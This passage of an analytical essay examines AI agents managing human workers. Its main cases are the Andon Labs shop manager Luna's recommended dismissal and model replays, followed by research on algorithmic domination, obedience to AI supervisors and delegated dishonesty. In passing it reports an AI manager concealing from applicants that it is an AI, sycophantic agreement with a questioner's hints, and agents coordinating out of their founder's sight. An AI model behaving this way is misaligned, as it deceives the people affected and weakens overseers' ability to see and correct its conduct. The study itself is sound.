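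It is unclear who held the earlier conversations. The Next Web says that Luna had given progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Mint says that Luna gave no warning, and quotes messages from the time. Mint's version fits better with another Andon Labs finding, reported by TechFeed, that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs the lab's café in Stockholm, had approved all 26 leave requests and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. If Mint is right, people had probably been disciplining the employee before Luna considered doing so, whereas The Next Web's version would mean that Luna had forgotten its warnings as well as its rules.

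### Who decided?

Andon Labs announced on 14 August 2026 that "an AI boss has fired a human employee." TIME's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), also credits the AI with the dismissal. NDTV more cautiously reported that the AI, Luna, recommended it. One way to judge between these descriptions is to ask what would probably have happened without each party's contribution.

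| Contribution | Who made it | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance policy | Luna | The lab could still have objected to the lateness, but without a written rule to cite |
| Request to look up the policy | Andon Labs | Luna would have gone on excusing the lateness |
| News of earlier formal conversations | Andon Labs | The employee would have received a verbal warning |
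| Recommendation to dismiss | Luna | Andon Labs would have had to make up its own mind |
| Review and dismissal | Andon Labs | The employee would have kept the job |

Andon Labs determined when the question of dismissal came up, what facts Luna considered and whether anything happened as a result. Luna's recommendation may also have made a difference, but it is hard to know how much because the lab never had to overrule it. The case that Luna held real power over dismissals would be much stronger if Luna had stuck to a verbal warning and the lab had accepted that.

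A human shop manager may also need prompting from head office, and people would still say that she fired someone even if the personnel department approved the dismissal and sent the letter, so one could object that this standard is too strict. But she usually raises the matter herself, and her superiors can blame her if she was unfair. Luna did not raise the matter, and Andon Labs would have had to answer for an unfair dismissal.

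The tracking condition gives a mixed result. An employee who is late for three in four shifts gives a manager a clear reason to act. Luna did not respond to that reason for months, so by itself it failed the condition. The Delft philosophers' wider view counts the human operators as part of the system. On that view, the system did respond, but slowly and only because people noticed what Luna had overlooked.

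Luna's change of mind is harder to interpret. It first justified a mild response by saying that no formal step had been taken earlier, then recommended dismissal when told that there had been such steps. A manager who responds to reasons should do this, but we would also expect it from a language model that goes along with whatever its questioner seems to want, and asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" suggests an answer. Andon Labs could test which explanation is right by telling the model about the same earlier conversations but adding that the employee had been punctual ever since. If the model still recommended dismissal, it would be following the hint in the question.

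Tracing is simpler, because people at Andon Labs had set up the agent, read its messages and employed the worker. Lukas Petersson, a founder, told reporters that the decision was neither illegal nor unethical, and that the lab would have intervened if it had been either. But the people who reviewed the recommendation had also prompted it, so their review was not much of an independent check.

Andon Labs therefore dismissed the employee, on Luna's advice. Humans in the loop noticed the problem, corrected the facts and took responsibility for the result, although the company says in its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". They could do so because the shop had only a few employees. The home-care agency's owner would find it much harder to follow 200 people's records closely enough to see what her software had missed.

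### Would another model have done the same?

By August, Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' announcement, although The Next Web's report on the dismissal names Sonnet 4.6. The lab replayed the case three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The lab later tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that critics had called too eager to please, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concluded that more capable models recommend dismissal more consistently.

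Three runs per model are very few, since a model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The replays also do not show whether a better model would have noticed the lateness unprompted, because people had raised it in the original case.

The same models were far too generous when hiring. After the dismissal, Luna looked for a replacement, and one applicant had warning signs that included frequent job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant and treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the problems with the last employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring them. The models also recommended hiring the applicant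 in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job.

Luna excused lateness, approved every request for leave and favoured a doubtful applicant. It became stricter about the lateness and the applicant only after people told it what to look for. Petersson said that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner and that the case did not show AI managers to be more ruthless. But he warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want to live with such models if they could also fire staff. The replays are compatible with this worry but hardly support it, since dismissing somebody who is late for 17 of 23 shifts is not ruthless.

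Newer models have already surpassed both models that Luna used. Luna lost the rota while running on Sonnet 4.6, so that failure is a particularly poor guide to what an agent would do in December 2026. The forgotten handbook may be a more lasting problem. An agent that works for months has to store notes outside the model and find the right one later, and a more capable model helps little if nothing prompts it to look. A calendar reminder to compare the week's arrivals with the policy might have helped more than a better model.

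### A start-up full of agents, and a marketplace for errands

At HurumoAI, a software start-up, AI agents supervised a human intern. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American that he created the agents and then set up the company with them. Two of the agents were co-founders and three were employees, and together they were responsible for running the company day to day. Ratliff oversaw his agents alone, whereas Luna had a Board that could read its messages and correct it. His agents could also talk to one another.

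Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* quotes the founder's description of an unexpected phone call from Ash, the agent that served as chief technology officer. The call implied that the agents were talking without his knowledge and deciding to do things he had not asked for. An intern at such a company might receive an instruction that came from an exchange between two agents that no person ever read. The intern could not easily tell it from an instruction the founder wanted, and would probably follow both.

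On RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can post paid tasks for people, an agent has much less authority. Someone who accepts a task agrees only to that task, for a price, and can ignore the next offer. The agent cannot put her on a rota or give her a warning, so she has no manager in the ordinary sense, though the agent can still have a good deal of power over her if she needs the money.

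It is also uncertain how many of the customers are agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 tasks posted in February 2026, some of them abusive, and found that software had submitted 99 of them, about a third, through programmatic channels. A simple script can use such a channel, so some of the 99 may not have come from AI agents, and an agent operating a web browser could have posted some of the other 204. The figure is also ten months old, and the site and the agents may have changed since then. It does suggest that, early on, people were hiring other people through a site designed for AI agents.

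### What one shop can and cannot establish

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that Andon Market had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, the company behind it. Andon Labs benefits from the attention and chooses which messages to publish. But it volunteered that Luna had needed a reminder, which made the story less impressive, and a co-worker confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires.

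This case is good evidence that an AI manager can write a rule and then lose track of it, conceal from applicants that it is an AI, or leave staff unable to sell a mug. Andon Labs still thought people were necessary for checking references, judging whether a dismissal was fair and telling the employee. Other firms may divide the work differently, and some will do so less carefully.

The shop provides almost no evidence of how common AI managers are, and little evidence of how good they are. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, NDTV reports, and the co-worker who spoke to Pirate Wires was more concerned about the lack of profit than about the dismissal. The OECD's entry on the case, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, lists the losses as the harm. But shops run by people also often lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs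 had no human-managed shop for comparison.

The guaranteed pay makes it especially hard to apply the case to ordinary workplaces. Luna's staff knew that a company guaranteed their wages and would review any dismissal, so they could safely treat their manager as a bit of a joke. A warehouse worker may respond quite differently to the same message if software can cut her shifts next week. Only controlled experiments, in which people do the same work under human and AI managers, can separate the effect of the manager from that of conditions like these.

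## The autonomy of people who take instructions from an AI

The Andon Market employee who found his job so easy under Luna clearly had some kind of freedom. But the company behind Luna could have replaced it overnight with a much stricter model without needing his agreement. Whether he was autonomous depends on how autonomy is defined.

### Discretion, understanding and freedom from domination

Autonomy can mean discretion, which is room to decide how to do a task. A care worker has discretion if she can choose whether to wash a client before or after breakfast. Autonomy can also mean acting for reasons one understands and accepts. A nurse who follows a strict hand-washing procedure has almost no discretion, but she knows why the procedure exists and would probably follow it even if it weren't required. A third meaning is freedom from domination, which people have when no one can interfere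 with their choices without having to answer for it.

In *Freedom at Work*, Vredenburgh argues that explanations of workplace algorithms are valuable in themselves because people need to understand the institutions in their lives to decide what attitude to take towards them. The paper gives the example of someone who asks how to be a good teacher in an oppressive society. A care worker who has to leave a client after 20 minutes faces a smaller version of this problem. If she doesn't know whether the time saved goes to a sicker client or just reduces overtime, she can't tell whether leaving is part of doing her job well.

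The home-care agency could take away any one kind of autonomy and leave the other two:

| How the agency works | Discretion | Reasons she understands and accepts | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The care workers own it and have voted for a strict lifting procedure | No | Yes | Yes |
| The care workers own it and run visits as they like, but nobody can explain the order in which the software puts them | Yes | No | Yes |
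| A kind owner explains everything and lets care workers run visits as they like, but can change this whenever she wants | Yes | Yes | No |

Worker-owners can repeal the lifting procedure or switch off the software at their next meeting. Staff at an agency with a kind owner might not notice that they lack this power until she changes her mind or sells the agency.

### The domination argument

On the usual liberal view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which has nothing to do with the American party, object that a slave with a kind master would then count as free. González-Ricoy (2014), in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy*, applies their idea to firms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

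1. A person is unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily with her choices, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces them to take her interests into account.
2. Employment contracts can't settle everything in advance, so the employer decides whatever they leave open.
3. The threat of quitting doesn't sufficiently restrain employers, because leaving is costly and the next job may be no better.
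4. The law doesn't sufficiently restrain them either, because it can't foresee every decision and managers need some flexibility.
5. Workers therefore remain unfree to some extent unless they have a binding say in how the firm uses its authority.

The first premise is the most controversial. González-Ricoy defends it with the example of a wife who depends on her husband's income. The husband shares the money and the decisions, but she still spends more cautiously than she would if he couldn't stop sharing. A liberal could reply that the example shows only that power often affects people, and that a worker who never thinks about her boss's power loses nothing. The two sides disagree about whether freedom depends on what happens to people or on what others could do to them.

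The claim that contracts are incomplete is easier to accept. The care worker's contract probably doesn't specify how long each visit should last, so the AI supervisor can shorten a visit.

Quitting is much harder for some people than for others. González-Ricoy lists what makes leaving hard, including unemployment, the loss of colleagues and having skills that are useful only at one firm. But he accepts that an experienced surgeon in Rotterdam can find another job much more easily than an unskilled worker in Detroit. Eurofound's survey of online platform workers fits this, since 68% of those aged 50 to 65 faced time tracking, compared with 80% of younger workers. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputations to find less closely managed work. Unemployment benefits or a basic income would make quitting easier for everyone, but they would help less if every local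 agency used the same scheduling software.

Some republicans go further and argue that the labour market as a whole dominates workers, because they must work for somebody. González-Ricoy's argument does not depend on this claim, which Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, considers central to recent radical republican theory but still underdeveloped.

González-Ricoy's conclusion rests only on freedom from arbitrary power, which other considerations, such as efficiency, could outweigh. Even with a binding say for workers, 150 care workers could vote to give the other 50 all the night visits. He accepts that the law must still limit what workers can decide together.

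Freedom from domination is a stricter requirement than the tracking condition. A considerate owner could satisfy the tracking condition by making the schedule respond to care workers' reasons, but the workers would be free from domination only if they had the power to make her do so.

### What an AI supervisor adds to a boss's power

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. They hold the firm's owners and managers responsible even if the software someday needs no human help, because people choose to install it and keep it running. On this view, the agency's owner dominates the care workers through the AI supervisor. That seems right, since she can change the supervisor's goals and the workers can't.

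But software can increase the owner's power. Muldoon and Raekstad draw on studies of ride-hailing and food delivery, including one in which Uber drivers had to accept trips without knowing the passenger's destination. A human dispatcher could also have kept the destination secret, so this opacity isn't new. Opacity is worse if nobody at the firm knows why the software made a decision. A human boss may hide her reasons, but she could usually give them. A language model can always write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

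Constant monitoring makes more interference possible. A human supervisor gets tired and can watch only a few people at once, while software can record all 200 care workers all day and react to every small delay. Muldoon and Raekstad also count small penalties as interference, because they make an option worse even if the worker still chooses it, so a mark on the care worker's record for staying late is interference even when she stays. Software can impose thousands of these marks with almost no human effort.

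Muldoon and Raekstad also argue that workers lose someone to bargain with. They quote a Deliveroo courier who said that riders had to follow the app's instructions exactly. Language models leave more room for bargaining because they can discuss an objection and change the plan, and Luna was generous with leave. But a human manager can also take a worker's side against head office, and may remember a promise that the firm would rather not keep. An AI supervisor's flexibility can end whenever someone changes its instructions or replaces the model.

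The best argument for AI supervisors is that they can be more consistent than people and easier to audit. González-Ricoy himself cites evidence from Randy Hodson that arbitrary treatment is much less likely when supervision follows standard rules than when it is direct and personal. Favouritism in handing out work is one of his own examples of arbitrary power, and software that has no information about who socialises with the boss might reduce it. Managers in the OECD survey behind *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also thought that these tools often improved their decisions. Their most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision turned out to be wrong.

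This reply works best for software with stable, published rules, and less well for an AI supervisor whose targets the owner can change every night. Language models may also be inconsistent, since GPT-4o gave different answers when Andon Labs replayed the same dismissal case. Records can make unfair treatment easier to prove, but they help workers only if someone independent of the owner can read them.

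Software can also direct people without anyone dominating them. Muldoon and Raekstad describe CoopCycle, a federation of delivery cooperatives whose software matches couriers with orders and calculates their routes. The couriers own their cooperatives, so they can decide together which delivery times are acceptable and what the software should optimize.

### An experiment with AI-managed wages

Many experiments on AI managers ask people to imagine one, but Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built two working AI managers for *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft as workers. In each of three ten-minute rounds, the players were asked to make an iron pickaxe, using whatever methods they chose, while an avatar of their manager watched. After each round, the manager rated them as beginner,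 intermediate or advanced, with a corresponding bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The human managers were players who had finished the practice session first. One AI manager applied human-defined rules about how fast a worker progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe, and the researchers fitted it to the distribution of human ratings. The other AI manager was a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, trained on the judgements of experienced crowdworkers who had watched annotated videos of the game. The remaining workers had a human manager who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before rating them.

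| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI cut bonuses by about 40% compared with human managers. It rated fewer people as beginners than the humans did, but it almost never gave the top rating. Perceived fairness was still as high as under human managers, and Dong and colleagues found no clear fall in motivation. The decision tree cut bonuses by about 60%, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell.

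Dong and colleagues explain the difference in two steps. Workers who thought their rating was fair were more motivated in the next round. Workers under human managers thought a rating was much less fair if it was below their own estimate of their skill, but this shortfall mattered less under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from software. As support, they point out that when a human gave ratings on the AI's advice, workers reacted to disappointing ones as they did under human managers. But the experiment measured perceived fairness, not emotion, so the explanation remains an inference.

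Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. Before they started, 61% of the workers had called themselves intermediate. The rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time, so about half or more of its ratings probably matched the workers' own.

The loss was small in absolute terms too. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so workers earned about $8.34 in total over three rounds under the rule-based AI, 4% less than the $8.67 earned under a human. Few people would resent that as much as losing 40% of their wages. The result also does not rule out a modest fall in motivation, because the margin of error for the rule-based AI includes a drop as large as the one under the decision tree. The workers were mostly young men who played for about 40 minutes and could not talk to one another. The managers gave no instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about pay than about being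 directed.

### Why contentment is weak evidence of fair treatment

Even so, the experiment shows how people can be content with a bad deal. The workers under the rule-based AI didn't know that human managers were paying 29 cents a round. They could compare their rating with their own idea of their skill, but they couldn't find out that nearly half of the ratings under human managers were "advanced". A care worker who sees only her own schedule is in much the same position.

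The AI's wages may still have been fair. The human managers received a fixed bonus, so generosity cost them nothing, and their ratings may have been too high. Judging fairness would require comparing people who did equally good work and then deciding what that work deserved. Morale surveys can't do either. They are better at detecting some kinds of trouble, as the decision tree's results show, so an employer should take complaints seriously but not assume that workers who don't complain are satisfied.

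Contentment is even weaker evidence about domination, because a person may be happy with a boss who could cut her pay tomorrow. Dong and colleagues worry that anger at human managers has helped to limit exploitation, and that AI managers may weaken this check. They want auditors to examine both a system's accuracy and whether it avoids such reactions.

### Monitoring and strain

We learn more about jobs from workload and health than from a single question about fairness. Eurofound analysed a 2024 survey of EU employees and found that those under algorithmic management reported higher demands, especially more intense work. They were also more likely to have job strain, meaning that a job demands more than people can handle with the resources it gives them, such as autonomy and support.

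The effects on workers depend on what the software does. Among people in strained jobs, performance monitoring was associated with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement, though the additional effect was small. Automated task allocation made no difference to these problems. Automated scheduling seemed to ease them slightly, although employees with automated schedules reported more strain overall.

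The survey can't show that monitoring causes exhaustion, because firms may be more likely to monitor jobs that are already exhausting. Still, it suggests that being watched may be harder on people than being told what to do next. If so, the agency could help its care workers by keeping the automated task list but stopping the timing of every visit to the minute.

### From coordination to compliance

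Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in their jobs. In healthcare, AI assisted doctors, who made the final decisions. In finance, it approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result to customers. One loan officer couldn't tell two clients in very similar situations why only one of them got a loan.

Five workers, including two crew members at a chain and a recruiting director, had an AI as a manager. The software didn't always give formal orders, but people had to justify departing from its output and rarely following it. The recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." One crew member said that after somebody came to check on them, the staff would follow the system for a while and then go back to working as they preferred.

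Lee and colleagues call this a move from coordination to compliance. When people coordinate, they can discuss who should do what and make exceptions. The software gave workers a ready-made plan, and they had fewer occasions to talk to managers or one another. The same crew member missed those conversations. He also wondered why one colleague was always at the bar, and whether it was really because she was faster. To find out, he would need to see how the software assigned shifts over several weeks, since an explanation of a single shift wouldn't be enough.

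A supply chain analyst defended compliance because anyone who ignores the system disrupts everyone else's work. He has a point, since if a care worker stays an extra 25 minutes, the next client has to wait. That is a reason to give her a way to tell the office and rearrange the day, but it doesn't show that the original plan was right. Five interviews are too few to establish how often coordination turns into compliance, and the systems were mostly schedulers and recommendation tools. AI agents that can discuss a schedule might preserve more of the conversation people used to have when coordinating, if the agents have the authority to change it.

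### What workers might gain

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine AI agents that imitate a particular manager's voice, appearance and decisions. Participants expected that an agent could answer questions patiently when the manager was travelling, and that workers might tell it things they didn't dare say to the manager. One worker had repeatedly had to explain her visa to a manager who didn't know the rules and then had to pass the details on to others, whereas an agent could remember them.

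The workers also worried about who would be accountable, whether they could trust the agent, and how much informal contact they would lose. All of this was imagined, so it is better evidence of what people hope for and fear than of what such agents do. One worker said that an agent would make people feel that someone was listening and would act on what they said. That feeling wouldn't guarantee that anyone would act, and it could make it easier for a firm to do nothing.

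AI guidance may also give people better work. A care worker who could safely do more nursing tasks, as the guided nurses did with heart scans, might have a more interesting job and a stronger claim to higher pay. She would have less discretion during those tasks but more choice about her career. Some people would find that worthwhile, particularly if they could later do the work without the instructions.

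### Losing and gaining skill

Two 2025 studies, one by Bellos and colleagues and the other by Kumar and colleagues, suggest that people can learn by following an AI's instructions, at least at first, because those who had practised with guidance also did better afterwards on their own. Neither study followed people long enough to show what happens to their skills after years of following instructions.

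Skills could suffer even if novices learn faster. An experienced care worker who waits for an alert may gradually stop looking for signs of illness herself. A new care worker may learn the steps without learning when to depart from them. Aloisi and De Stefano warn that automated assessments can erode professional judgement, but there is much less evidence of how quickly or how often this happens.

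The interviews by Lee and colleagues suggest some ways it might happen. One doctor said the AI tools were too opaque to help her much during training, so she learned to use them after developing her own judgement by other means. A radiologist said the software showed everyone the same information, although experts wanted short signals they could check quickly and trainees needed reasons they could learn from. In the workplaces where AI acted as a manager, people also lost conversations in which they had learned from colleagues.

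Loss of skill would make domination worse. As González-Ricoy notes, people with scarce skills have some protection from arbitrary treatment because they can easily leave. A worker who can do her job only with the firm's software would have much less protection. The agency could reduce this risk by asking trainees for their own judgement before they see the AI's, and having everyone occasionally work without the AI.

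### Consultation and a binding say

Workers know things about a job that its software's designers don't, so consulting them can improve the software. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested this for the OECD at three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, whose design the researchers could change to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which represents employees, then discussed the design and agreed on a version they thought would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

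The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation in which the participants judged the gains themselves. Milanez calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries. German firms may also be an unusually favourable setting, because many have works councils and are used to negotiating with them.

Elsewhere, consultation may give workers little influence. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 63% of the firms in the OECD's survey claimed to consult workers, but they mainly consulted managers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD and so has an interest in the matter, also cites Nordic evidence that the harms are smaller where workers have substantial influence. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and that collective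 bargaining should cover its design. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) found that such talks worked better where workers had support for a collective voice and employers could not easily walk away.

González-Ricoy would ask whether workers have a right to take part in decisions and whether managers must accept the result. Suppose the agency's care workers persuade the owner that no visit should be shorter than 30 minutes. Clients get better care, and the workers get a more manageable day. But if the owner can restore the 20-minute visits next month without asking the workers, they still depend on her goodwill.

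## Refusal and responsibility among those who carry out instructions

If the home-care agency's owner brings back the 20-minute visits, her care workers can still refuse to carry them out. An AI that works through people might therefore come with a safeguard that robots lack, because each worker can notice a harm and then refuse to cause it or report it. Refusal works as a safeguard only if four premises hold:

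1. The worker can see the harm.
2. She judges it wrong.
3. She can afford to refuse.
4. Her refusal stops the act.

If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, refusal would prevent only 41% of harms (0.8⁴).

The argument also has a political version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants, to stay in power. They worry that advanced AI could remove this dependence and let a small group, or even one person, stage a coup. By this reasoning, an AI that directs people is less dangerous than one that replaces them, because the people can still refuse to cooperate.

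Large abuses happened because enough people cooperated. Rulers needed their cooperation, so mass refusal could have stopped the abuses, but this does not show that people are likely to refuse.

### What a worker can see

The care worker whose sick client lost 25 minutes could see the harm. She would be less likely to notice if every client in the district lost five minutes a day, since she sees only her own visits.

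Dividing a job into small tasks can also hide its purpose, as in Krook's example of a crime split among strangers. Organisations run by people also divide their work, but their managers usually know part of the plan, and some may object or leak it. When an AI supervisor does the planning, there may be nobody between the owner and the workers who knows enough to object or leak the plan. Software that splits up a job to save time may hide the job's purpose just as well, even if nobody intends to deceive the workers.

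People may also see what they are doing but be persuaded that it is acceptable. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, re-examined an experiment by Leib and colleagues on advice and honesty. Advice that encouraged dishonesty raised it by about 15% compared with no advice, while advice that encouraged honesty had no significant effect. Knowing whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference. A worker who knows that her instructions come from software may therefore be no more sceptical of the reasons it gives.

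### The price of refusing

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people refuse instructions to cheat when refusing costs them money. In one task, participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned the reported number in cents for each roll. In another, they declared their earnings from a short job, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Some participants wrote instructions for another person, who did the reporting for them. The people who received these instructions followed only about 25% to 40% of those that told them to cheat as much as possible.

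That is encouraging, although the sums were small and nobody could lose a job. The instructions were also to do something plainly dishonest, which might not be true of an AI supervisor's instructions.

A high refusal rate gives less protection when the AI can ask somebody else. If each person has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that ten people all refuse is under 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028).

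Workers who can refuse an instruction with little risk to themselves are often those whose refusal has the least effect. A worker on an errand marketplace risks little by ignoring an offer, unless she needs the money, but someone else may accept it a minute later. A care worker who refuses a visit at eight in the morning is much harder to replace by nine, but she risks losing shifts or her job, and her refusal may harm the client who needs the visit.

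Reporting a harm is different because one report may be enough. If all 200 care workers could see a dangerous practice and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 98% chance of at least one report (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This assumes they decide independently, but fear of dismissal may silence many of them at once. Even so, protecting the few who report would probably help the agency's clients more than appealing to all 200 to refuse.

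### Obedience to human and AI supervisors

Researchers compared obedience to human and AI supervisors in four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In the first three, participants played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble and proposed a salary cut for a single parent with a two-year-old child. Their supervisor then told them to make the cut $4,151, saying that single parents are likely to be absent more often. In the fourth, participants recommended a bonus for someone they believed was a real partner in the experiment. The supervisor told them to recommend only eight cents, saying that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted.

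The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (instruction − first choice)

A score of 0 means that the participant didn't change her mind, and 1 means that she obeyed fully. An officer who first proposed a cut of $1,000 and then raised it to $2,000 would score 0.32. The average scores were:

| Task | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
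|---|---|---|
| Salary cut, written instruction | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Salary cut, spoken instruction | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Salary cut, with a human described as compassionate and good at planning | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Salary cut, with a human described as poor at both | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Bonus for a supposed partner | 0.40 | 0.29 |

People generally followed the AI less than they followed a human supervisor, but they followed an unfeeling human supervisor no more than the AI. Describing the AI as able to feel emotions didn't make people more obedient to it.

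The difference does little to protect the single parent. Based on the average scores from the first experiment, an officer who began with a cut of $1,000 would end at about $1,760 under the AI and $1,980 under the human. In that experiment, people who usually obey their bosses without question and people with more work experience seemed especially likely to follow the AI less than the human. The habit of obeying bosses apparently didn't carry over fully to software, though it might as AI supervisors become more familiar.

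When nobody stands to be hurt, the difference between obedience to an AI and to a person can disappear. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins that vanished one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign became a plus. This took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. When participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when another participant from the same recruitment site had chosen it. Evidently, many people will give up money to follow an AI's rule even when they have no practical reason to.

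Robots have also persuaded people to do what they believed was harmful. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes a milder version with ten shock buttons. Eighteen of the 20 people who took orders from a robot pressed all ten, as did 18 of the 20 who took orders from a professor. The experiment shows that a robot can get most people to obey such orders, but the groups were too small to show that robots and professors have equal authority. The true rate for either could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

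The difference was clearer for boring work. In SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, 63% of participants obeyed a robot that told them to rename computer files, while 75% obeyed a human. Participants also renamed fewer files under the robot, an average of 224 compared with 355 under the human. Working slowly is a mild form of resistance that has much lighter consequences than open refusal, but an AI supervisor that times every task would detect it.

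An AI supervisor that gives orders by phone may be easier to disobey than a boss in the room. Across the variations of Milgram's original experiment, an average of about 55% of people obeyed to the end when stopping meant directly confronting the experimenter, but only about 11% did when they could stop without a confrontation. The rank of the person giving orders also seems to matter. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people followed harmful orders from women as readily as from men, possibly because professional rank overrode stereotypes about leadership. If rank matters that much, software may acquire a good deal of authority simply because the agency calls it a supervisor.

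Together, the experiments suggest that people obey an AI about as much as they obey a human, or somewhat less. No participant risked losing a job by refusing, so workers may well find it harder to refuse.

### When owners set vague goals

Köbis and colleagues also studied the people who give instructions to machines. They randomly assigned 597 participants to report their own die rolls or to delegate the reporting in one of three ways. Some wrote an exact rule for each possible roll, others chose example data to train the machine, and others turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The share who were honest fell as the instructions became vaguer:

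- 95% when they reported the rolls themselves
- about 75% when they wrote exact rules
- about 50% when they chose training data
- about 15% when they set a goal on the dial

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and the results for those people were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking for something dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that she is cheating, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

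Vagueness seems to matter more here than whether the recipient is a machine. When participants had to write instructions in ordinary language, they said only about a quarter of their instructions requested cheating, though independent raters put the figure at 40%. In the die-roll task, participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. In the tax task, the difference was significant but small. Participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income on average, and people to declare 85%.

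An overtime target gives the agency's owner the same kind of distance. She only sets a number, and never has to tell anyone to abandon a sick client. The AI supervisor turns the number into an instruction to leave at 10:20. If the client is less obviously ill, the care worker may see this as ordinary scheduling and not recognise the order as wrong. People's willingness to refuse openly dishonest instructions gives little protection in such a case.

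The comparison between the owner and the participants is imperfect. In the die-roll task, participants could earn more than their roll paid only by lying, while an owner can reduce overtime in many honest ways. She may also know her clients and fear inspectors. But if she wants savings without looking closely at how the software finds them, setting it a target makes that easy.

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that help people claim ignorance of what a machine will do. They also tested several kinds of warning on four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. These models are now well out of date, so newer ones may respond differently. Specific bans, such as "Never shorten a visit after a report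 of illness", are still worth having because they make the owner decide what she will not accept and are harder to ignore than a wish that clients be treated well.

### Gaps, crumple zones and abundance

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers usually say that a person is responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it. According to Krook, Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. Matthias argued that manufacturers cannot foresee or control everything an autonomous machine does, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

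Organisations faced a similar difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, long before AI. When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to find one who is clearly to blame. An AI supervisor makes this harder. After a harmful short visit, the owner can say that she set only a general target, the overseer that she had 2,000 visits to watch, the developer that it had never heard of the client, and the care worker that she followed instructions. The tracing condition is meant to prevent cases like this, where no one is clearly responsible.

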